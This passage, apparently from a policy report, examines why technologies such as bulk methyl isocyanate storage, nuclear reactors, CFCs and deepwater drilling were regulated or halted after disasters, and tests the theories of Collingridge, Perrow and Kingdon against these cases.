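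Their companion paper on accidents, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), reached nearly the opposite result. They followed almost 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of more than two thirds. Because companies chose whether to join, the estimate relies on a statistical correction for that choice. The two results are compatible, because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. A voluntary programme may work best where companies already have a reason to act.

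### Why nobody banned methyl isocyanate

Entrenchment is a poor explanation for the survival of MIC. The chemical industry as a whole was deeply entrenched, but MIC was only one of more than 60,000 chemicals in commercial use in the United States, according to *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988). It was used mainly to make a few insecticides that competed with many others. The large stocks were even easier to give up. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* notes that large German and Japanese chemical companies would not store MIC in big tanks, and DuPont later made and consumed it within the same process. Banning bulk storage would have cost farmers little, yet neither India nor the United States banned it.

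The European Community came closest to a ban in 1987, when it lowered the methyl isocyanate threshold for the Seveso Directive's main duties to 150 kilograms, less than one percent of what the Bhopal tank had held. Plants could still keep more, but doing so became more troublesome.

One reason for the leniency was that the evidence pointed to the company. Managers had switched off the refrigeration and left the flare unrepaired, and reporters could compare Bhopal with a better-equipped plant in West Virginia. This suggested that the remedy was better management. India also wanted pesticides for its farmers and foreign investment for its industry. It did halt the Bhopal plant, which never resumed production, but the loss was small because the plant was already losing money. Critics of risky technology were not calling for the abolition of chemical plants either. Even the sociologist Charles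 Perrow, who wanted to abandon nuclear power, thought chemical plants could be made safer.

Governments later banned carbaryl, the active ingredient in Sevin, because of the effects of its ordinary use on health and the environment, not because of the Bhopal leak. The European Union withdrew approval in 2007, and India banned it in 2018, 34 years after the leak.

### The stock at Institute

The Institute plant kept storing MIC for a quarter of a century after Bhopal. Union Carbide sold its pesticide business to the French company Rhône-Poulenc in 1986, and the plant later passed to Bayer. At its peak under these owners, it could hold roughly 200,000 pounds (about 90 tonnes) of MIC, more than twice the contents of the Bhopal tank.

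On 28 August 2008 a vessel in another pesticide unit exploded and killed two workers. The blast threw the vessel, which weighed several thousand pounds, across the plant. It could have hit an above-ground tank holding nearly seven tons of MIC about 25 metres from the explosion. Blast mats shielded the tank, and it did not leak. Investigators for the House of Representatives found that Bayer had tried to use a port-security law to keep details from the public. In August 2009 the company promised to cut its MIC stock by 80 percent and stop storing the chemical above ground.

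Two further developments ended MIC production. In 2010 EPA concluded that aldicarb, a pesticide made from MIC, could leave residues in food that were unsafe for infants and young children, and Bayer agreed to phase it out. In January 2011 the company announced that it would make MIC for only a little longer. Residents asked a federal court to stop it from restarting the unit, which had been shut for safety improvements, and the judge temporarily blocked the restart. Bayer abandoned the restart in March. The process safety rules had applied to the plant throughout but never required it to stop storing MIC.

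### Inherently safer design

The refrigeration, scrubber and flare at Bhopal all controlled a danger that the company could have avoided creating. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, had argued in a 1977 lecture, three years after Flixborough, that engineers should try to remove hazards before adding devices to control them, because a plant cannot leak a dangerous substance it does not hold. This approach is now called inherently safer design. EPA's definition lists four methods: use less of the substance, replace it with a less hazardous one, handle it under milder conditions, or simplify the process so that an accident is less likely.

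EPA ranks the alternatives by how much has to work when something goes wrong. Passive measures, such as a wall around a tank, work without power or human action. Active measures, such as alarms and the Bhopal scrubber, must be running. Procedural measures, such as a rule against filling a tank to the top, depend on people following them. Managers at Bhopal switched off the refrigeration to save money, but they could not have switched off the protection a smaller tank gives.

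Companies have often adopted safer designs when they saw an advantage, but they have resisted any duty to do so. They argue that a regulator cannot know a complex process as well as its operators, and that removing a hazard from one place can move it to another. A smaller tank, for instance, may mean more lorries carrying the chemical through towns. The rebuilt Flixborough plant started from phenol, which is much harder to ignite, but factories elsewhere made the phenol with a process that can also explode. DuPont's process used up MIC as fast as it made it, but four workers died at the company's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014 after a leak of a different chemical used in the same production unit.

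These are good reasons for caution about requiring a specific design, but weaker reasons against requiring companies to look for safer ones. Even so, EPA asked for comments on such a requirement in 1995 and left it out of the 1996 rule. In 2008 New Jersey required plants to review safer alternatives, but not to adopt them. Contra Costa County in California, which has several refineries, went further and required safer systems where feasible. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a chemical security bill that would have let the government order some plants to adopt safer methods, but the Senate never voted on it.

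### The federal rule since 2013

In April 2013 a fertiliser warehouse exploded in the town of West, Texas, and killed 15 people. President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety, which led to a new EPA rule in January 2017, a week before he left office. It required oil refineries, paper mills and chemical manufacturers to examine safer alternatives. It did not cover ammonium nitrate, which had exploded at West and is still not on EPA's list. The Trump administration delayed the 2017 rule and removed most of it in 2019. The Biden administration restored many of the requirements in March 2024 and strengthened some of them.

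The 2024 rule is the first to require some plants to act on their search for safer methods. All refineries and chemical manufacturers with the most hazardous processes must examine safer alternatives. Some must also assess whether inherently safer designs are practicable, though they do not have to choose one, and must install at least one practicable passive safeguard or an equally protective combination of other measures. These are plants within a mile of another such plant, plants that have had a recent accident, and refineries that use hydrogen fluoride, a very toxic gas, to make high-octane petrol. Most of these duties start on 10 May 2027, according to Mondaq.

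On 24 February 2026 EPA proposed to require reviews of safer alternatives only for new processes, not existing ones. No plant would have to install anything as a result of its review. This was the agency's fourth proposal in ten years to change its Risk Management Program, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026). Outside audits, which the 2024 rule requires after one accident, would either be dropped or be required only after two accidents in five years. Plants would no longer have to give the public information about their chemicals on request. EPA's online search tool would remain, but without its map.

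EPA estimates that the changes would save about $235 million to $240 million a year, mostly from dropping the duties on safer technology. It argues that it has no specific data showing that these duties prevent accidents, and in 2019 it found that places with similar requirements did not have lower accident rates than the rest of the country. But New Jersey had only zero to two accidents a year in the relevant industries, which EPA concluded in 2022 was too few to show whether its requirements reduced accidents. Accident counts are also the wrong test of a safer design, whose main benefit is to make the worst accident smaller. A plant with a half-tonne tank could leak as often as one with a 40-tonne tank and still be much less dangerous.

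Minovi (2026), in *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*, compares the repeated reversals to a game of ping pong. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, by Earthjustice, a campaign group that opposes the proposal, counts more than 2,800 incidents at regulated plants since 2004, with 113 deaths and more than 20,000 people injured or seeking medical attention. About as many people die on American roads in a little over a day. That helps explain why the programme rarely gets sustained attention, though the rules exist mainly to prevent a disaster far larger than any of those incidents.

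In September 2026, EPA also narrowed the use of the general duty in the 1990 law by deciding that a plant's federal air permit need not enforce it, according to National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review* (2026). The duty still applies, but residents can no longer invoke it when they challenge a permit.

Comments on the main proposal closed on 11 May, according to EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*, and the agency had expected to finish in late 2026. It had apparently not published a final rule by early December, so the 2024 rule remains law. Plants have five months to prepare for its duties, which the government is trying to remove before they take effect.

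## Technologies that were halted or phased out, 1979 to 2023

Steam boilers, mines, airliners, cars and chemical plants all stayed in use after their worst accidents. Nuclear power is the usual counterexample. After reactor accidents in Pennsylvania in 1979, Ukraine in 1986 and Japan in 2011, some governments closed all their reactors, some left theirs idle for years, and others only tightened the rules. Two other halts followed the discovery of a hole in the ozone layer in 1985 and an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010.

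### Three Mile Island and the missing orders

On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The reactor building held in nearly all the radioactivity. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of events that shaped technology policy, rates the harm as too small to measure.

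Most American reactors kept running after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Reactors had supplied 12.5 percent of the country's electricity in 1978, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, kept the others made by the damaged reactor's manufacturer shut down until their owners had modified them. It issued no operating licences in 1979, but by the end of 1990 it had licensed 49 more units to run at full power. The country then had 112 operable reactors, up from 69 at the end of 1979, and they supplied 19 percent of its electricity. The undamaged Unit 1 at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and ran until September 2019, according to *Physics Today*. In 2024 its owner announced plans to reopen it.

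New orders had stopped, but the yearbook's figures put most of the collapse before the accident.

| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–1974 | 129 | 16 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 |
| 1983–2003 | 0 | 23 |

In the four years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, utilities cancelled almost three times as many reactors as they ordered. Koomey and Nathan Hultman note in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Utilities had expected demand for electricity to keep growing by about 7 percent a year, but growth slowed to around 3 percent after the 1973 oil shock. By 1975 they had 35 percent more capacity than they needed at peak demand, compared with their usual target of 15 to 20 percent. Interest rates then rose to about 20 percent around 1980,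 which made any plant that took years to build very expensive to finance.

Hultman and Koomey (2013) conclude from the early cancellations that the Three Mile Island accident explains much less than people assume. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) disagree, arguing from the American goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000 that the accident halted the growth of the fleet. But by 1978 utilities were ordering two reactors a year, so almost nobody was still building towards that goal. The accident cannot have caused a collapse in orders that began four years earlier. It probably caused some of the 71 cancellations that followed, and it may have discouraged utilities from ordering again once they needed new plants.

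### How a safety rule can work as a halt

No federal law banned new reactors after 1979, but a safety rule can have nearly the same effect as a ban if complying with it makes a new plant cost more than the alternatives. In the 1970s and 1980s the NRC often added requirements while plants were under construction, so builders had to redesign them and sometimes tear out finished work while the utility paid interest on everything it had already spent. In a hypothetical case, a two-year delay on $2 billion borrowed at 15 percent would add about $645 million to the debt in interest alone.

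Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, traced the rising cost of one standard American design from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase. The amount of steel and concrete that workers installed per hour dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after the accident. For the containment building, the airtight shell around a reactor, the team attributed about 30 percent of the cost growth between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interrupting work. The rest had other causes, including design changes and poor management. One survey found that skilled workers on nuclear sites were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked tools or materials or got in each other's way.

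Analysts disagree about how much regulation is to blame. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that growing requirements made plants steadily more burdensome to build. The Cato Institute, though usually hostile to regulation, says that the effect of the rules is hard to separate from that of management and design mistakes, and that some rules responded to real dangers, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Koomey points out that costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. Roger Pielke, a political scientist, replies that several other countries avoided an increase like the American one, and infers that policy choices caused it (Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*). Regulation clearly made American plants more expensive, but costs were already rising and demand was already weak.

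A safety rule helped to stop a finished nuclear plant at Shoreham, on Long Island. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required emergency plans for the ten miles around each reactor and expected local governments to help prepare them. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part. New York State backed the county, and their opposition delayed the plant. The NRC licensed the plant, which had cost about $5.5 billion, for full power in April 1989, but by then the owner had given up and agreed with the state to close it. It shut two months later without ever entering commercial service.

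California had gone further than any federal regulator. In 1976, three years before the accident, it barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Such a moratorium can last indefinitely because someone else has to meet the condition for lifting it.

According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, no reactor construction started in the country between 1977 and 2013. Utilities then began building four reactors. The owners of two in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The other two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than double the original estimate of $14 billion.

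### Italy after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 an explosion destroyed the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and a fire in the core spread radioactive material across Europe. About 30 people died within three months. AI Impacts gives a World Health Organization estimate of about 9,000 later cancer deaths, which other researchers dispute. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Within five months, countries had agreed on two treaties, one on reporting nuclear accidents to each other and one on helping after them. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, credits this speed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already had the experts and members needed to draft treaties. Neither treaty required anyone to close a reactor. The Soviet Union modified its other reactors of the same type and restarted the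 three surviving units at Chernobyl. Ukraine, which needed the electricity, ran the last of them until December 2000.

Italy, more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl, gave up nuclear power altogether. Its reactors had supplied 3.9 percent of its electricity in 1985, according to IndexMundi's *Italy*, which reproduces international energy statistics. Five weeks before the accident, the government had approved a plan for several large new plants, but Italy had been announcing such plans for a decade and building little. *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (Baracca, Ferrari and Renzetti, 2017), a history sharply critical of the programme, reports that towns kept refusing to host plants. In Viadana, on the river Po, 91 percent of voters rejected one in 1984. Only the plant at Montalto di Castro, north of Rome, had a realistic chance of completion.

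Opponents began collecting signatures for a referendum in the summer of 1986. Italian referendums can only repeal existing laws, so voters were asked about three measures instead of whether to close the reactors. The measures were the government's power to choose a site when local councils would not, payments to towns that accepted plants, and the state electricity company's right to join nuclear projects abroad. About 65 percent of the electorate voted on 8 and 9 November 1987, and about 80 percent of those voters chose repeal, according to the Environment & Society Portal, an environmental history site. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported the result as a vote against expanding the programme.

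Italy's government went further than the 1987 referendum required. It closed the Latina plant that December, converted the almost finished Montalto plant to conventional fuel, and decided in July 1990 to shut the last two reactors permanently, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Italy*. Nuclear power's share of electricity had already dropped from 4.6 percent in 1986 to 0.1 percent in 1987, so the reactors had been idle for nearly all of that year. Oil, gas and imported electricity, some of it from French reactors, filled the small gap.

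Italy's five-year moratorium on nuclear power expired in December 1993, but the government continued to exclude it, according to the IAEA. Silvio Berlusconi's government revived the nuclear programme in 2008 and negotiated to buy four French reactors. World Nuclear News' *Italy announces nuclear moratorium* reported that after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the industry minister, Paolo Romani, suspended the plan so that Italy could decide "not influenced by the emotions of the moment". Opponents had already secured another referendum, and Berlusconi admitted in April that the suspension was partly meant to prevent the vote. About 95 percent of voters rejected the programme in June.

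### Germany, Japan and France after Fukushima

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 flooded the backup generators at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors lost cooling and melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes. Radiation killed nobody at the time, and AI Impacts gives a modelled estimate of 130 eventual cancer deaths. The evacuation caused many more deaths, mostly among the old and sick.

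The accident reopened Germany's debate over nuclear power. In the autumn of 2010 Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years beyond the limits in the 2002 phase-out law. Two weeks after the tsunami her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed since the 1950s, to a coalition led by the anti-nuclear Greens. On 30 June 2011 parliament voted 513 to 79 for a phase-out that in effect restored the earlier timetable, except that the eight reactors already shut never reopened. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the reactors' owners about €2.4 billion in compensation.

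Renewable sources supplied about 17 percent of Germany's electricity in 2010 and more than half in 2023, so they more than replaced the lost nuclear output, though they could have replaced coal instead. In a 2019 working paper, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated what German power stations would have done if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports made up most of the difference in the first years, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Their figure depends on a model of the electricity market, but the direction of the effect is hard to doubt, since the reactors were cheap to run and would have displaced coal and gas whenever they were open.

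Japan depended on its reactors more than Germany did. They supplied 29.2 percent of its electricity in 2010, according to Power Magazine, and the government planned to raise that to about half by 2030. Each reactor had to stop about every 13 months for an inspection, and by custom its owner asked the local governor and mayor for consent before restarting it. After the Fukushima accident these officials withheld consent, so the reactors stopped one at a time, although no law ordered them to shut. By May 2012 none was running. Two restarted that summer and ran until September 2013, after which Japan had no nuclear power for almost two years.

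Japan had no power cables to neighbouring countries, so it could not import electricity. It burned more imported gas, coal and oil, asked people to use less power, and in 2011 recorded its first annual trade deficit since 1980. Electricity prices rose, and the economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that at least 1,280 more people died in cold weather from 2011 to 2014 because they used less heating. That is about ten times the modelled number of cancer deaths from the Fukushima accident.

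In September 2012 Japan's government announced that it aimed to end nuclear power by the 2030s. It lost the election that December, and its successors dropped the aim. A new, more independent regulator issued stricter standards in July 2013, covering tsunami defences, backup power and severe accidents. The first reactor to meet them restarted in August 2015. By early 2026, 15 had restarted, including one at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which belongs to the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi. Reactors supplied only about 9 percent of the country's electricity in 2024, and the government wants them to supply about 20 percent by 2040.

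At the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, France got about three quarters of its electricity from 58 reactors. The prime minister ordered a safety review within days, and in January 2012 the regulator concluded that the plants could keep running if the operator added emergency equipment able to survive extreme events. A 2015 law set a target of cutting nuclear power to 50 percent of electricity by 2025, but the government postponed the target to 2035 and parliament abolished it in 2023. One plant with two old reactors closed in 2020, and President Macron has since backed at least six new reactors.

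### Does nuclear power's share predict the response?

| Country and accident | Share before | Main decision | What replaced the power | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Chernobyl | 4% (1985) | Phase-out after the vote of November 1987 | Oil, gas and imports | Government plans a return |
| Germany, Fukushima | About 25% | Phase-out, June 2011; last reactors closed April 2023 | At first coal and imports, later renewables | None reopened |
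| Japan, Fukushima | 29% | Unlegislated moratorium, then rules from July 2013 | Imported gas, coal and oil | 15 reactors restarted |
| France, Fukushima | About 75% | Safety rules, 2012 | Not needed | New reactors planned |

As the claim predicts, the country with the lowest nuclear share of the four gave up nuclear power permanently, and the one with the highest adopted rules. But Germany and Japan had similar shares and different outcomes, and other countries fit the claim poorly. Britain got about 16 percent of its electricity from reactors and kept its plans for new ones. China got about 2 percent, so it could easily have given up nuclear power. It stopped approving new plants for a year and a half, then resumed, and now builds more reactors than any other country. Switzerland got nearly 40 percent and still decided to build no more, although it let its existing plants run for as long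 as they were safe.

A very high nuclear share of electricity probably rules out a quick exit, since France could not have replaced three quarters of its electricity in any reasonable time. Below that level, the share is a poor guide to what a government will do, because it measures how much power would be lost but not what could replace it. Germany could turn to its coal plants and its neighbours' grids. Japan had no neighbouring grids to draw on, but local politicians could keep a reactor shut by not agreeing to restart it, while people across the country shared the cost of the missing power.

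### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon, were developed around 1930 as nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants. By the 1970s manufacturers also used them in spray cans, air conditioners, foam and the cleaning of electronics. CFCs had caused no accident, but in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They therefore drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields the ground from radiation that causes skin cancer.

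The industry called the hypothesis that CFCs deplete the ozone layer unproven. DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed them to be harmful. The Option Space writes that the industry lobbied successfully against regulation for ten years, which is true of most uses but not of spray cans, the largest. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Spray cans had accounted for about half of American use, but other propellants were already available and cheaper, and many customers had switched before the ban. Refrigerators and air conditioners had no such alternative, and nobody restricted the use of CFCs in them. World CFC production fell for a few years, then rose again as those other uses grew.

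In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Countries had signed the Vienna Convention, a treaty promising cooperation on the ozone layer, two months earlier, although AI Impacts lists it as a result of the discovery. The Montreal Protocol, signed on 16 September 1987, did follow the discovery, and it required industrial countries to freeze their use of CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it by 1998. Developing countries got ten more years, and members could not buy CFCs from countries that stayed outside. Scientists had not yet settled what caused the ozone loss when governments signed, and flights over Antarctica produced the strongest evidence that CFCs were responsible in the same weeks.

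DuPont looked for alternatives to CFCs in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, because they would cost several times as much and nobody had to buy them. In 1986 it told regulators that substitutes could be ready in about five years if the rules created a market. It announced in March 1988, after the treaty, that it would stop making CFCs. This timing fits poorly with the common explanation that the treaty succeeded because of DuPont's substitutes, and with the claim in The Option Space that the company had already developed profitable ones. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, argues more generally that regulation encouraged both the research that improved the alternatives and their adoption. Governments needed a producer who believed a substitute was possible and expected to sell it, but they did not need a finished one.

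Later agreements moved the end of production to 1996 in industrial countries and 2010 in developing countries, and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay. The world has phased out about 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990. The ozone over Antarctica should recover around the 2060s. Many of the first replacements were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

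CFCs were entrenched. American industry put the value of equipment that depended on them at more than $100 billion. But the Montreal Protocol limited production and trade rather than use, so people could keep their refrigerators until they wore out, refilling them with recycled gas if necessary. Governments waited where stopping would have harmed users directly. American patients could buy CFC asthma inhalers until the end of 2008, thirty years after the ban on most other sprays.

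### The drilling moratorium of 2010

On 20 April 2010, gas surged up a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig at the surface. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the sea floor that should have sealed the well, failed. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked oil for 87 days. Three weeks before the explosion, President Obama had proposed opening more of the American coast to drilling.

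On 28 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered a six-month moratorium on drilling new wells in more than 500 feet of water. It stopped work at 33 wells. The moratorium did not apply to platforms already producing oil, and federal waters in the Gulf supplied nearly 30 percent of American crude oil.

Hornbeck, which supplied ships to the rigs, sued, and on 22 June a federal judge in New Orleans, Martin Feldman, blocked the moratorium. He found that the government had not explained why the failure of one rig made every other deepwater rig unsafe. He also criticised its safety report, which appeared to say that outside engineers had approved a general moratorium, though several of them said they had not. An appeals court declined to restore the order while the case continued. On 12 July Salazar issued a new moratorium defined by the type of equipment a rig used, and gave more evidence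 about blowout preventers and the shortage of ships to deal with another spill. He lifted it on 12 October, seven weeks early.

The Interior Department had estimated internally that the moratorium could eliminate up to 23,000 jobs, and a government report that September lowered the figure to between 8,000 and 12,000 temporary losses. In a 2014 study, the economist Joseph Aldy compared employment in the coastal counties of the Gulf states with employment in similar places inland. He found that the parts of Louisiana most dependent on oil had gained jobs and wages overall, while much of Florida's Gulf coast had lost them as tourists stayed away. Rig owners had kept many of their crews, expecting to drill again soon, and BP was paying tens of thousands of people to clean up the oil. His result covers the spill, the clean-up and the moratorium together, so it does not isolate the moratorium's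 effect, but it does show that the predicted heavy job losses did not occur.

Lifting the moratorium did not immediately restart drilling. New rules required an independent engineer to certify the design of each well and its blowout preventer, and companies had to run a formal system for managing safety. Operators also had to show that they could cap a blowout on the sea floor, which none of them could do until the industry had built the equipment. The government approved the first new well of the kind covered by the moratorium on 28 February 2011, more than four months after the moratorium ended, a delay that companies called the "permitorium". Here too a safety rule in effect halted drilling, but the companies could meet it within months and had a strong incentive to do so. Gulf output fell from about 1.55 million barrels a day in 2010 to 1.3 million in 2011, then reached a record of nearly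 1.9 million in 2019.

Salazar also broke up the agency that had both collected the government's oil royalties and policed the drillers. The House of Representatives passed an offshore safety bill in July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it. A stricter rule on blowout preventers followed in 2016, which the Trump administration relaxed in 2019 and the Biden administration partly restored in 2023.

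### What the halted cases share

Most lasting halts hit industries already in decline. American utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors by 1975, Italian towns were refusing them, Germany had passed a law in 2002 to close its reactors, and American regulators had taken CFCs out of spray cans in 1978. Passenger airships also fit the pattern, since the Hindenburg fire ended a service that aeroplanes were about to replace. Japan's nuclear industry and offshore drilling in the Gulf were expanding when disaster struck, and both resumed under stricter rules. The pattern rests on a handful of cases, and Germany fits it only over the longer term, because Merkel's government had extended its reactors' lives shortly before the tsunami struck Japan.

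The American collapse in orders, the CFC treaty and the drilling moratorium let people keep using the equipment they already had, whereas Italy and Germany permanently closed working nuclear plants. Those plants supplied 4% of Italy's electricity and about a quarter of Germany's. Germany is therefore the strongest case against the claim that entrenched technologies get safety rules rather than bans. The harm from its decision was mostly hard to see, because the electricity supply continued and people who died from coal smoke could not know that a closed reactor might have saved them.

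Who made the decision affected how long it lasted. One judge could suspend the drilling moratorium within weeks because a minister had ordered it with an inadequate explanation. Nearly the whole German parliament supported the country's nuclear phase-out, and an energy crisis delayed it by only three and a half months. Italy's government waited twenty years before trying to revive nuclear power, and voters stopped it again.

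Several of the nuclear decisions now look less final. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and the Swiss government has proposed lifting its ban on new plants. World Nuclear Association's *Italy* reports that the country's current energy plan projects about 8,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, enough for more than a tenth of its demand. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, has called his country's exit a mistake, though his government has not reopened any reactors. By contrast, no government is trying to bring back CFCs, because refrigerators work just as well without them.

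## Explanations offered since 1980, tested on the cases

Governments have reconsidered giving up reactors but not CFCs, which suggests that the quality of the substitute may matter more than how many people depended on the old technology. Scholars began to offer general explanations in 1980, each emphasizing a different fact about a technology or its politics. Scoring the earlier cases on those facts shows which facts are associated with safety rules and which with halts.

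### Collingridge: early ignorance, late cost

David Collingridge set out his "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). According to Croy's philosophical critique, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), Collingridge thought people could avoid a technology's harms only if they knew what the harms were or would be and could still change the technology. The dilemma is that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. In Collingridge's example, designers could easily have altered the car in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the smog. Seventy years later everyone knew about the smog, but the car had become very hard to alter.

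Changing a technology late is expensive because other technologies have come to depend on it and must change too. Genus and Stirling describe another process, which Collingridge called the hedging circle. Planners who fear a shortage of electricity more than a surplus build extra power stations. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the planners conclude that they were right. American utilities planned in much this way until the 1970s.

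Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much of it is worth buying without being able to predict the harm. He also points out that knowledge is a matter of degree. The effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of a petrol car in 1908. The earlier cases support him. The danger of aircraft crashes was already obvious in 1926, when Congress regulated aviation while airlines had hardly any passengers.

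CFCs fit the first half of the dilemma better than any other case, because more than forty years passed between their invention and the first warning about ozone. They fit the second half less well, because industrial countries ended production 22 years after that warning even though CFCs were widely used in refrigerators.

A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, argues from such cases that Collingridge's dilemma is real but seldom prevents control. Supporters of regulation often fail in their first attempt or two, because the industry can argue that the harm is too small to matter or that controls aren't feasible. The first argument weakens as the industry grows, and the second as engineers develop the controls. American car safety law followed roughly this course. The article adds that airliners and reactors are easier to control than Collingridge expected, because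 a small number of skilled operators run them and engineers can build in several layers of protection.

Collingridge used "control" for any change that society imposes, whether a seat belt rule or a ban. His dilemma therefore implies that both will be costly once a technology has spread, but it doesn't predict which one a government will choose. It also doesn't explain why Germany closed its reactors despite the cost and Britain did not.

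### Perrow: what to abandon and what to put up with

Charles Perrow came closer to an answer in *Normal Accidents* (1984), published about half a year before the Bhopal leak. He focused on systems that are both interactively complex, meaning small failures combine in ways that operators cannot understand at the time, and tightly coupled, meaning the effects spread before anyone can step in. His main example was Three Mile Island, where maintenance workers had left two valves closed, a repair tag hid one of the warning lights, and another light showed only that the relief valve had been signaled to close, not that it had closed. All the main failures happened within thirteen seconds. Perrow concluded that systems like this will sometimes have accidents whatever their owners do, since each new safety device adds another part that can fail.

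He then charted technologies by their potential for catastrophe and the cost of the alternatives. He recommended abandoning those with a high potential for catastrophe and cheap alternatives, and put nuclear power and nuclear weapons in this group. He would have restricted some marine transport and DNA research, which were somewhat less dangerous or harder to replace. He would have tolerated and improved everything else, including chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic.

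The positions on the chart were rough, and Perrow himself called his method "impressionistic", according to a 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law. Perrow ignored deaths among operators and left out ordinary pollution. He counted an accident as a catastrophe if it killed more than 100 passengers or other users, and gave special weight to bystanders and future generations. He accepted that abandoning nuclear power would do "serious" economic damage, but thought this might be better than an accident that contaminated a populated area.

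Perrow was giving advice and did not claim to forecast what governments would do. He interprets some disasters, in the book's closing passage (reproduced in CAIDA's *normal accidents*), as a warning to "abandon this, it is beyond your capabilities" and others as a reason to redesign or regulate. After the Fukushima accident, Perrow (2011) wrote that private nuclear firms have the incentive, and often the political and economic power, to resist effective regulation.

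Even so, the chart works fairly well as a forecast for one of the three groups. Chemical plants, air traffic control, mines and roads all kept operating after 1984, under rules that mostly became stricter. It does worse on nuclear power, which Italy and Germany gave up while France, Britain and China kept it. Perrow gave nuclear power a single position, although the cost of alternatives varied by country. Germany, unlike Japan, could import electricity. A separate chart for each country would correct that but would still fail for China, which could easily have done without its reactors and went on to build many more.

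Perrow's reasoning fails more clearly for methyl isocyanate (MIC). He expected accidents at chemical plants to kill hundreds of people, not thousands. By his reasoning, governments should have abandoned the bulk storage of MIC after Bhopal, because it had a high potential for catastrophe and a cheap alternative, but they allowed it to continue. The Hindenburg fire killed 36 people, well below his threshold, yet passenger airships disappeared. CFCs don't appear on the chart because they did their damage in ordinary use.

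Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call Perrow's advice "overly pessimistic". They argue that he considered only one kind of engineering remedy, adding backup devices. Engineers can also remove the hazard, as Trevor Kletz recommended, or separate the parts so that trouble spreads slowly, and these changes often make a system simpler. Perrow's two axes leave out the possibility of redesign. If a dangerous system can be redesigned at a bearable cost, a government has a reason to write rules instead of giving the system up.

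### Kingdon: a problem, a solution and the right politics

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* also appeared in 1984. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington to find out why officials take up an issue at one moment and not another. He described three mostly independent processes. Events and statistics draw attention to problems. Specialists work up proposals, often for years and without a particular disaster in mind. Politics changes with elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. A new law becomes likely when all three favour it at once, during a short opening that Kingdon called a policy window.

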